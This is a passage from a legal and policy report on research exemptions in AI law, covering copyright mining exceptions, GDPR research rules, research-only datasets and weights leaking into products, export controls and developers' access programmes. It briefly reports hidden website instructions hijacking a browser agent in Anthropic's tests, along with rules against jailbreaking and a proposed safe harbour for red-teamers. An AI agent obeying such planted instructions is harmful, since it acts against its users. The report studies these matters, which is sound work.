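| Downloading images to build the index | Lawful, under both exceptions according to the appeal court | Article 4 or a licence |
| Downloading the images again for training | Nothing | Article 4 or a licence |
| Training the model | Nothing | Article 4, if training counts as mining, or a licence |
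| Distributing the model or running it for customers | Nothing | A licence, if the model or its output reproduces protected works |

Whether training counts as mining is still unsettled. Quintais says most lawyers now accept that it does, though not necessarily for every copy a developer makes in the process. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) addressed the question in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, the first on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice. An Advocate General's advice does not bind the court, but the judges often follow it.

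*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Szpunar considers training usually permitted under Article 4. Developers must not take works from obviously illegal sources or get around technical barriers, and they must respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts opt-outs made through robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a website that automated programs should avoid, and says that written terms may also suffice if current programs can reliably interpret them. But the court may not rule on these points. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) reports that he advised the judges to declare the questions on training inadmissible because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles.

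German courts have examined companies' own copying in cases brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians. In GEMA v OpenAI, decided in Munich in November 2025, the court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics. According to an editorial headnote in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's online collection of judgments, section 44b covers copies made while assembling training data but not copies made during training. An appeal is pending, and Szpunar's opinion supports the opposite view on training.

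The same Munich court ruled against Suno, an American company that generates music, on 31 July 2026. The order, published as LG München I (2026), even prohibits copying certain songs in the United States to train a model. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) explains that Suno had got around YouTube's download restrictions, so it lacked the lawful access that the mining exception requires. These cases support the reply to the laundering charge because judges examined what the companies had copied, but both companies had trained their own models.

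The reply is less convincing when a university trains the model and publishes the weights. A company that downloads the weights does not need the training images or texts, so it may never copy that data. The first Stable Diffusion was close to this case because university researchers helped train it. However, two companies also took part, and a court might hold them jointly responsible for the copying.

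In the running example, the university could train its language model on web pages under Article 3, including pages whose owners had opted out of commercial mining. The company would then download the weights and train them further on job applications. It would not have copied any of those pages, so it would have had no opt-outs to check.

Copyright law might still apply to the company if the weights contain copies. The Munich court held that a model that can reproduce a song contains a copy of it, and compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music imperfectly. On that view, the company makes a new copy of every memorised work when it downloads the model, and Article 3 does not protect the company. Article 3 would not protect the university's release of the model either, since it allows copying but not offering protected works to the public.

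The UK High Court reached the opposite result in a case that the picture agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI. Brechtel explains in *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* that the court found no infringement because Stable Diffusion did not store the photographs. On this view, the company in the example would normally be free to use the weights.

Even the Munich approach protects only works that a model has memorised, which may be a small part of its training data. An author whose writing improved the model without being memorised would have no claim against the company. Senftleben has instead proposed a levy on generative AI providers for output that could replace human work. Authors would then receive money from commercial use without having to prove which works a model had copied, though a levy on creative output might not apply to a hiring tool.

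### Research under the GDPR

Training data also contains personal information, from names in news articles to faces in photographs. The GDPR has no complete exemption for scientific research, but it relaxes several of its rules:

- Researchers may generally reuse data that someone collected for another purpose, and keep it for longer than usual.
- National or EU law can allow them to use sensitive data, such as health records, without consent.
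- Researchers who obtained data from another source need not contact each person if that would take disproportionate effort.
- They can refuse to delete data if deletion would seriously impair the research.

In return, Article 89 requires safeguards, such as using no more data than necessary and replacing names with codes where possible. Researchers also need a legal basis for using the data.

These GDPR rules can cover commercial work and research outside universities. Recital 159 calls for a broad reading of "scientific research" that includes technological development and privately funded projects. Some regulators have read the term more narrowly. In a preliminary opinion of January 2020, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, said research must aim to increase society's collective knowledge and wellbeing, "as opposed to serving primarily one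 or several private interests".

An organisation that later uses research data for a commercial purpose needs its own justification for that use. When an organisation pursues research and another purpose at once, the exceptions to people's rights that Article 89 allows apply only to the research. A company with a joint research and product team would therefore have to separate the two uses, which is difficult when both depend on the same training run.

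Data protection authorities have gone further than copyright law in asking companies to check where a model came from. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, addressed cases where one organisation trains a model unlawfully and another deploys it. If the model still contains personal data, the deployer should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer broke the law. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, although it does apply to any new personal data that users enter.

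This check would catch a university that had ignored the GDPR, but it would not stop a company from using a model that a university had trained lawfully under the research rules, even if the company could not have relied on those rules itself.

### The Commission's definition of scientific research

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a definition of research for the GDPR. To qualify, research must contribute to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways, aim to increase society's general knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. It "may also aim to further a commercial interest".

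The wording resembles the Supervisor's 2020 test, except that private interests no longer count against a project. Recital 159 already includes privately funded research, so the technical change is smaller than it seems, but a definition in an article would be binding, unlike a recital. Other parts of the proposal would also increase the benefits of qualifying as research. Researchers could reuse existing data without the usual test of whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one, and could more often avoid informing people from whom they had collected data directly.

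The company in the running example would have a reason to claim research status, because people sent it their applications to get a job, not to train a product. The company could argue that its ranking tool applies existing knowledge in a new way and might make hiring fairer. A regulator could answer that a tool built mainly for sale does little for general knowledge, especially if the company publishes nothing. The proposed definition does not require publication or specify how large the public aim must be compared with the commercial one.

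The UK has already adopted a broader definition in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which covers any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether commercial or not. A British company's work could therefore count as scientific research under data protection law and still fall outside the UK's copyright exception for text and data mining.

In a joint opinion in February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the Commission's proposal for a common definition of scientific research but asked for clarifications. They objected much more strongly to the proposal's narrower definition of personal data, which would remove some datasets from the GDPR altogether.

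The Commission proposed its GDPR changes separately from the AI Act amendment that took effect in July 2026. The European Parliament and the Council must both approve the changes, which do not appear to have become law as of early December 2026.

Legislators could have borrowed a stricter limit from the GDPR. Under Recital 162, an organisation that processes data for statistical purposes should not use the data or the results to support decisions about any particular person. A similar limit on research would let the company study old applications to learn how employers choose staff, but not use the results to rank new applicants.

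## How research datasets and model weights spread into products

A limit on later use, such as the GDPR's rule for statistical data, works only if later users know where a dataset or model came from. That knowledge often disappears in a few ordinary steps. A team releases a dataset or model for research only, and other people copy it to sites the team does not control. Some of them make derivatives, such as a cleaned version of the dataset or a model trained on it, and publish them under new names. Whoever uploads a derivative also chooses its licence, and often picks one that allows commercial use. A company then builds on the derivative, perhaps without knowing that it came from a research-only release.

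Research datasets and model weights can end up in products without anyone acting in bad faith, since each person may see only one step. According to *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020), the creators of many datasets ask for non-commercial use only but cannot enforce this once other people have copies.

### Two datasets withdrawn in 2019

MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft researchers released in 2016, contained about 10 million photographs of some 100,000 people, taken from the web. DukeMTMC consisted of videos recorded on Duke University's campus, for testing software that tracks people across cameras. Both datasets' terms prohibited commercial use. They disappeared from their official websites in April 2019, after an investigation criticised how their creators had collected the data and what others were doing with it. Microsoft told the press only that "the research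 challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the rules on research with human subjects, but not through any official channel.

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied how researchers used MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC after the datasets were taken down. They listed the known derivatives of each dataset, collected the papers that cited the dataset or a derivative, and read about a fifth of them (276 of 1,404 for MS-Celeb-1M and 275 of 1,393 for DukeMTMC) to see which had used the data. In these samples, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. If the samples were representative, that means roughly 270 and 370 uses in a year when neither dataset was officially available. In a blog post about the same project, *Facial recognition datasets are being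 widely used despite being taken down*, they counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after June 2019, many of them published at leading conferences.

Copies made the withdrawals ineffective. Anyone could still download MS-Celeb-1M from two public archives, and five derived datasets still contained its images. Peng and colleagues found no remaining copy of the original DukeMTMC, but two derived datasets still held some of its images. Most of the continued use was of derived datasets. Researchers used DukeMTMC-ReID, which contains cropped pictures of individuals for testing whether software can recognise the same person again, far more than the original videos. Software apparently did all the cropping, so creating the dataset took much less work than filming and labelling people from scratch.

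Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that offered models already trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Only three repeated the dataset's restriction to non-commercial research, and the other 18 had licences that allowed commercial use. A careful company could not easily have looked up the original terms, because Microsoft's licence had disappeared along with the website.

It is also unclear whether the licence applied to trained models, which Peng and colleagues describe as a potential loophole. A company that trained a commercial model on a non-commercial dataset would fairly clearly break the licence, but downloading a model that someone else trained on the same data has much the same effect and appears to be common. ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, is also limited to non-commercial research and education, yet standard programming tools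 such as PyTorch and Keras come with models trained on it. A PyTorch representative said that such weights "may be considered derivative enough to be ok for commercial use", but added that there was no official answer.

Peng and colleagues have good evidence about papers and repositories but much weaker evidence about products. Their evidence on commercial use comes mainly from 14 online discussions in which programmers asked whether such use was legal, and they call their findings tentative. A later check, *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023), found only four GitHub projects still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022. The withdrawal may have slowly taken effect, but the search relied on the dataset's name, so it would have missed projects that used a derivative under another name.

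Companies can also use research data to test and promote products without copying it into them. Academics created Labeled Faces in the Wild in 2007 to test face recognition, when the software was not yet good enough to sell. The best accuracy on the test rose from 84.5% in 2010 to 99.9% by 2021. Commercial systems produced three of the 38 results on the dataset's website from before 2014, and 41 of the 49 from after 2016. In 2019 the website added a warning that the test could not show whether a product was fit for sale, but companies had already been using the test in their advertising for years.

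### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The licence for LAION-5B, the image index at the centre of the Hamburg case, allowed commercial use from the start. Problems arose when LAION had to withdraw the index. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material by comparing digital fingerprints of its images with those of known material. He also used classifiers and similar-image searches to find new candidates, which outside organisations then verified.

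According to LAION (2024), Thiel's report included 1,008 of the dataset's more than 5.8 billion links. LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and asked everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. It then removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead, using fingerprints from child protection organisations in Britain and Canada. On 30 August 2024, it released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion pairs. Applicants have to give their affiliation and agree to use the data for research, but the licence itself allows almost any use, including sale, if users keep the copyright notices.

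LAION also found a safe way to repair old copies. Holders can compare their copy with the new index and delete any entries that the new index lacks. Because LAION also removed millions of harmless entries, holders cannot tell from the comparison which links led to illegal images.

Models trained on the old data were harder to deal with. Thiel praised the new dataset in ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". An older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had called the most popular model for generating explicit images, was easy to download until the company Runway removed it from Hugging Face in late August 2024. That was eight months after LAION withdrew the data, and the removal did not affect copies people had already downloaded.

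A similar case followed in 2025. Researchers had used NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images, to build tools that detect nudity, including tools for moderating online content. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that nearly 680 of the images showed minors and were known or suspected abuse material or otherwise harmful. The dataset had been available for download since June 2019, and more than 250 academic works cited it, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. The charity reviewed 50 of these works and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had used the trained classifier or model. The download site no longer offers the identified images, but removing them does not change the classifier already trained on the dataset. The charity counted only academic works, so its figures don't show how many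 products used the dataset or the classifier.

### From LLaMA to Llama 2

Meta announced the language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company chose a non-commercial research licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse" and decided case by case which academics, public bodies and industry laboratories could have the weights.

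This arrangement lasted about a week. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that on 3 March someone posted a file-sharing link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Copies soon appeared on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. One programmer got the 13-billion-parameter version working on a laptop. Five days after the leak, Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* that Meta said it would continue to share its research openly.

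Two academic groups then showed how cheaply others could turn the weights into a chatbot. On 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, described a Stanford project based on the smallest LLaMA model. They used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for less than $500, then fine-tuned LLaMA on them in three hours on eight processors for less than $100. In a blind test, five of the project's students preferred Alpaca's answers in 90 comparisons and the OpenAI model's in 89.

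LMSYS, a team from several universities, released *Vicuna* on 30 March 2023. The team fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, for around $300. It reported that Vicuna reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, though it used another AI model, GPT-4, to judge the answers and called the test "fun and non-scientific".

Both teams kept Meta's restriction. Taori and colleagues prohibited commercial use of Alpaca for three reasons: Meta's licence prohibited it, OpenAI's terms did not allow its output to be used for competing models, and they had not made Alpaca safe enough for general use. They asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights, and later closed their public demo, partly because its content filters were inadequate. But they published the training data and the recipe, so anyone with a leaked copy of LLaMA could repeat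 the work and ignore all three reasons. A research-only licence doesn't bind someone who downloads a leaked copy without accepting it. Copyright may not help much either, since it is uncertain whether it protects model weights.

Alpaca would also have fallen far below the one-third limit in the European Commission's later compute test. Fine-tuning it took 24 processor-hours, about 0.03% of the 82,000 that LMSYS gives for training the LLaMA model it was based on.

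On 18 July 2023, Meta (2023) released Llama 2 free of charge for both research and commercial use. The company mentioned more than 100,000 requests for access to the first version and argued that openness makes models safer because many people can test them. It did not mention the leak, so it is hard to know how much the leak influenced the decision. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for a separate licence. *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (Robison, 2023) presents this requirement as a way to keep out competitors. The licence also forbids using Llama 2 or its output to improve other large language models (Meta, 2023). Vicuna had started as a research-only derivative, but its team rebuilt the chatbot on Llama 2, which made it available for products.

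Meta released LLaMA for research only, then released a model for commercial use less than five months later, in July. Nobody has counted the products that used leaked LLaMA weights in between, and most companies had no reason to use them after the commercial release.

### Rebuilding a restricted model

Restrictions can fail to contain a capability even without a leak. In May 2024, Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, which predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other biological molecules. It offered the model only through a web server, without code or weights, partly to protect the commercial interests of its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which uses the model to develop drugs. Scientists objected that they could not reproduce the results. In November 2024, DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use. Only academic scientists could get the weights, and only on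 request, according to a *Nature* report relayed by Human Progress. The terms also prohibit commercial use of the model's predictions, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia*.

Other groups built their own versions of AlphaFold 3 from the published description. Several restricted commercial use, as DeepMind had, but at least two models, Boltz-1 and Chai Discovery's Chai-1, had permissively licensed weights by the end of 2024. MIT (2024) describes Boltz-1 as the first fully open-source model to match AlphaFold 3. A drug company that could not use AlphaFold 3 under DeepMind's terms could use Boltz-1 without asking permission.

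DeepMind's licence seems to have kept its weights from spreading. But a licence covers specific files and does not stop others from training a new model with public data and a published method. For DeepMind, this mainly meant losing a commercial advantage. If a laboratory restricted a model because it was dangerous, the same sequence of events would mean that the restriction had only delayed similar models, as DeepMind's did by about six months.

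A competitor can also train its own model on another model's output, as the Alpaca team did with OpenAI's. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models. According to The Next Web, the White House accused Moonshot of building it by distillation from Anthropic's closed model Fable. If the accusation is correct, anyone can now download a model with abilities that Anthropic offered only on its own terms.

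### How often licence terms disappear

The cases above are all well known, and ordinary projects may behave better. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) examined ordinary projects on a much larger scale in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. They collected the licence labels of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face, up to April 2025. For 9,112 popular models, they searched GitHub for Python software that mentioned the model by name. They kept only the repositories whose code loaded or ran the model, rather than just mentioning it in a comment, which left 136,375 repositories using 6,999 models. They then compared each model's licence with that of the software using it.

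Of 362,424 such pairs, 128,568 (35.5%) broke the model's terms under the rules the researchers drew up. The table gives the share of applications that kept the same type of licence as the model they used.

| Type of licence on the model | What it typically asks of users | Applications with the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Keep the copyright and licence notices | 91.9% |
| Copyleft | Publish modified versions on the same terms | 25.3% |
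| Non-commercial | Make no commercial use | 6.7% |
| Share-alike | A weaker form of copyleft | 1.7% |
| Machine learning | Avoid certain uses and pass the restrictions on | 0.4% |

The share of pairs in conflict fell from 35.5% to 3.2% when Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Commission's licence compatibility rules. The share fell mainly because most of the conflicts involve licences written specially for machine learning (the last row of the table), which the Commission's rules do not cover. Many of these licences allow commercial use but require software developers to include the model's terms. If a developer puts a permissive licence on an application and forgets to include those terms, that counts as a violation, even if nobody uses the model in a forbidden way.

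Non-commercial licences matter more for research exemptions. In four of the ten most common kinds of conflict, a non-commercial model ended up in software with a permissive or public-domain licence. Together these four kinds account for 12,646 pairs, or 3.5% of the total. Even these pairs do not prove commercial use, because the software may be a student's free project. But a company that later finds the software may conclude from its permissive licence that commercial use is allowed.

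Developers seem to neglect licence terms whether or not the terms restrict them. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) followed 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application. Among artifacts with a permissive label, 96.5% of datasets and 95.8% of models lacked the licence text that such licences require. Even when a model came with a complete set of notices, only 5.75% of applications kept them. Keeping a notice costs nothing and does not limit what a company can sell. If developers overlook a condition that easy to meet, they probably lose many research-only terms through carelessness too, and clearer labels might prevent some of that.

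Licence labels can also be wrong before any software developer sees them. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) audited 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections for fine-tuning language models. Legal and AI experts traced each dataset to its sources and licence. They found that popular hosting sites listed no licence for more than 70% of the datasets and had error rates above 50%. Some labels were more permissive than the dataset's creator had intended. Jewitt and colleagues relied on such labels in their 2025 study, so they would have missed any restriction already missing from the labels.

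All three audits measure how licence terms pass between public files, and none measures deployment. They cannot cover the private code in which companies build most of their products, or show which model runs behind a commercial website. They also count a repository with one user the same as one behind an app with millions. Finding out what is in products would require information from the companies. Peng and colleagues suggested in 2021 that governments might have to give companies a reason to disclose the datasets and models they deploy.

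### Publication in export law and in the AI Act

In the EU, publishing a model can bring it under the AI Act. But American export controls generally do not apply to technology that is already published, because a licence requirement cannot keep information from foreigners who can download it.

This principle shaped the first American rule on exporting model weights. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs export controls, issued the rule in January 2025 as part of a wider framework on advanced chips. It created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to many destinations abroad, but not to publish them worldwide.

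The exclusion also extended to models that were not open. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule did not control closed models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model, so the threshold would have risen whenever someone released a larger open model. Models derived from open weights were also not controlled, according to an analysis in the National Law Review, as long as the additional training stayed within 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the operations used for the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher.

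If the largest open model had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ would not have been controlled, despite being over the basic threshold. A company could also have trained the open model further with up to 5 × 10²⁵ operations and exported the result without a licence, even if it kept the new weights secret.

The rule never took full effect. It came into force on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). On 13 May, two days before the compliance deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The general exclusion for published technology is older than the rule and did not depend on it.

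Each approach suits its own purpose. Export controls are meant to keep a technology from foreign rivals, which is hopeless once it is public. The AI Act is meant to protect people who rely on a product, and their risk begins when it becomes available. But the two create opposite incentives for a developer that cares only about its legal duties. The export rule would have given a company a reason to publish a powerful model, even though publication cannot be undone.

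The American government has since acted against closed models more easily than against open ones. In June 2026, it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). Anthropic ran those models itself, so it could refuse access. After Kimi K3 appeared the following month, officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) mentions possible sanctions against laboratories accused of distillation. Such measures could stop American companies from using a model or dealing with its maker, but could not remove copies already on people's computers.

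### Benefits of open release

Thiel could search LAION-5B for abuse images because LAION had published it. Most developers of large image generators keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't search it the same way. LAION argues that open datasets are safer for this reason, and that research others can repeat depends on them. It still took about 21 months for anyone to find and report the images.

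Open weights let universities study models they could not afford to train. Taori and colleagues built Alpaca because academics had no accessible model close to the commercial ones, and so could not properly investigate why such models invent facts or repeat stereotypes. Jonathan Weissman, an MIT professor who did not work on the biology model Boltz-1, told MIT News that it would be "enormously enabling" for his laboratory and the wider field. Peng and colleagues worry about derivatives but acknowledge that they also have benefits, since sharing data saves other researchers from having to collect it again.

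Businesses also benefit from open models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists regulated work, authorised security testing and the analysis of sensitive data as legitimate professional uses. A hospital or law firm can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' or clients' files to another company. According to PPC Land, 77 organisations signed a letter in July 2026 defending open weights. The signatories include Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, some of which sell closed models.

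Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a company post, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said Anthropic had never advocated a ban. But he rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate because it sells closed models that compete with open ones. Still, testing models for particular dangers would not restrict most of the research in this section, and Alpaca and Boltz-1 would probably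 have passed.

Users also benefit because nobody can recall published weights. A decision in Washington could cut off Anthropic's foreign customers from Mythos and Fable, whereas a laboratory in Nairobi with its own copy of an open model can finish its experiment, and another group can repeat it ten years later with the same file.

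## Research terms in AI developers' own policies

Researchers who cannot download a model have to use it on its developer's terms. The large developers launch some products as "research previews", allow certain research in their usage policies, and give vetted specialists less restricted models. Their safety frameworks also specify at what stage of a model's life precautions begin. In each case, the company granting the exemption also decides who qualifies.

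### Research previews

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, and said it wanted feedback on the system's strengths and weaknesses. A million people signed up within five days. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023. OpenAI began selling a $20 monthly subscription in February, but the free version was still labeled "Free Research Preview" months later.

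OpenAI released ChatGPT as a "research preview", a label that signalled users should expect mistakes but did not restrict who could use it or what for. Students and office workers could therefore rely on it from the first day. The label also did not protect OpenAI from regulators. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT went offline there for about four weeks.

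A similar launch today would almost certainly count as placing on the market under the EU AI Act, even if the product were free. California's SB 53 is less strict here because it does not count access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model as deployment. A developer could argue that a preview has this purpose, which is plausible with a thousand testers but not with a hundred million users.

Some later previews did limit access. In August 2025, Anthropic released a browser extension, Claude for Chrome, as a research preview for 1,000 subscribers. Websites can contain hidden instructions that hijack such an agent, and in Anthropic's tests these attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new protections and 11.2% with them. By the end of the year, all paying subscribers could use the extension. The preview limited how many people were exposed to a known danger while Anthropic worked on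 it, but the company alone decided when the remaining risk was acceptable.

Anthropic was stricter with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that only a small group of organisations received it in April 2026. Six months later, any security researcher with a paid plan could apply for a successor, Mythos 5.1, subject to identity checks. The release of Mythos Preview was much closer to a controlled trial than ChatGPT's release, because Anthropic knew who the users were and could end their access.

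### Research exceptions in usage policies

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a developer's products. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026, makes exceptions to particular prohibitions but has no general exception for research.

For example, users may not look for weaknesses in other people's computer systems, but they may do security research on systems they own, with the owner's permission, or within an authorised bug bounty programme. This exception depends on the consent of whoever could be harmed, and a student can use it as easily as a professor. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy allows research if it does not enable real-world harm, target live systems without authorisation or give practical help to attackers. Compliance with these terms is harder to check in advance, because a researcher can get permission before starting but cannot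 know what others will do with a published method.

Other prohibitions have no research exception. Anthropic forbids using its models to alter how easily a biological agent spreads, even for vaccine work. It also forbids training another AI model on Claude's output without prior authorisation. A project like Stanford's Alpaca, which trained a chatbot on an OpenAI model's answers, would need Anthropic's permission to do the same with Claude's, even if nobody sold the result.

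Developers sometimes relax a rule that interferes with research. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025) eased limits on political content, partly because those limits had blocked legitimate policy research.

The policy's rules for high-risk uses are more precise about when they apply. They exempt internal research and analysis, but not the final recommendation delivered to someone. If the company in the running example had built its hiring tool on Claude, it could test its rankings on old applications under this exemption. Before an employer used a ranking to reject a real applicant, a qualified person would have to review it, and the applicant would have to be told that AI had produced it. These duties begin when the tool affects someone, whether the company sells it or uses it in-house. However, Anthropic sees only what customers send to its models, and may never learn what an employer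 did with a ranking.

The newest research exception is in Anthropic's ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the ban applies only to extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. The company's announcement exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and "model testing and research", according to Goa's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (2026).

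That exemption appears in the announcement but not in the policy, where only the word "needless" supports it. Recital 109 of the EU AI Act creates a similar problem because it offers researchers more than the articles provide. Someone who insults a model hundreds of times to see whether its answers get worse has a purpose, but it may not be obvious from the conversation. Goa notes that Anthropic enforces the ban with an existing feature that lets Claude end a conversation, and that the company has published no figures on how often this happens.

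The same study could also break Anthropic's rule against jailbreaking a model (getting it to ignore its safeguards) without prior authorisation. A researcher who tested whether abuse weakens a model's safeguards might be exempt from the ban on cruelty but still lose their account for jailbreaking.

### Verified access for security and biology

Even when a policy permits research, automated safeguards may block it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work because defenders and attackers use the same skills. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore run programmes that loosen the safeguards for people they have vetted. Members must still follow the usage policies in full.

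| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming weaknesses | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, developing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users |
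| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Defensive work similar to Defense Access | Organisations and individuals |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Authorised test attacks, controlled research on weaknesses | Organisations |

The checks become stricter with each tier. Under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, individuals show a government photo ID, describe the planned work and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and confirm that they have certain security controls. For Red Team Access, these controls include background checks on staff, and in-house teams must also provide evidence such as professional certificates, conference talks or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

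OpenAI requires individuals to verify their identity and protect their accounts with a physical security key. For organisations, an outside firm checks the business and OpenAI then reviews its eligibility and suitability, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

Anthropic lets universities apply as organisations, but its evidence requirements for Red Team Access are written for in-house security teams, testing companies and government teams. A university laboratory that develops attacks for a scientific paper may struggle to show that it fits any of these categories. Independent researchers can get only the lowest tier.

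OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier may add very little to standard access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of a set of sensitive cybersecurity requests with standard access and 2% with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI says some of its newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards for Blue members. For the most sensitive work, the exemption effectively starts at Daybreak Red, which individuals cannot apply for.

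Biologists need separate approval. Members of Anthropic's cyber programme still face the ordinary biology safeguards, though the company mentions a Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI announced special access for life science research when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Better safeguards can reduce the need for such programmes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that after an update, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. But The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* notes that dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology is still blocked.

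Both cyber programmes separate research from deployment more clearly than most of the laws covered so far. Members may use the models only for their own organisation's security work. OpenAI bars them from using Daybreak in anything they offer to customers and refers companies that want to do this to a separate partner programme. Anthropic requires a new application for each service or product. It accepts services in which the member's staff run the model and customers receive only finished work, such as a report. Products that let customers prompt the model directly are not yet eligible.

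Under OpenAI's terms for organisations, members must also disclose any material change to their application, and failing to do so is a serious breach of contract. Anthropic normally keeps members' data to monitor for misuse. These conditions make a change of purpose easier to notice than when a university gives away model weights, but researchers have to let a company keep records of unpublished work.

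Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI can suspend or terminate access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for safety, security or its business. OpenAI needs some power of this kind because vetting cannot reveal what a member will do later. Its *Request Daybreak Access* says the checks are not expected to prevent all misuse.

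### A safe harbour for outside evaluators

Verified access helps people who use a model to study other systems. But the developer can close researchers' accounts for trying to find faults in the model itself. It can also choose to authorise only evaluators it expects to be friendly.

In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend the accounts of researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. To tell researchers from attackers, a developer could let universities or other independent bodies vet applicants, or give reasons for each suspension and allow appeals. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in support.

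Developers would give up little by promising not to sue, since the promise gives nobody new access and they could still sue anyone who broke the rules. The promise not to suspend researchers' accounts is harder to accept, because an attacker can claim to be a researcher and suspending an account may be the fastest way to stop an attack. Independent vetting would solve much of this problem, and it would also prevent a company from rejecting applicants because it feared their results.

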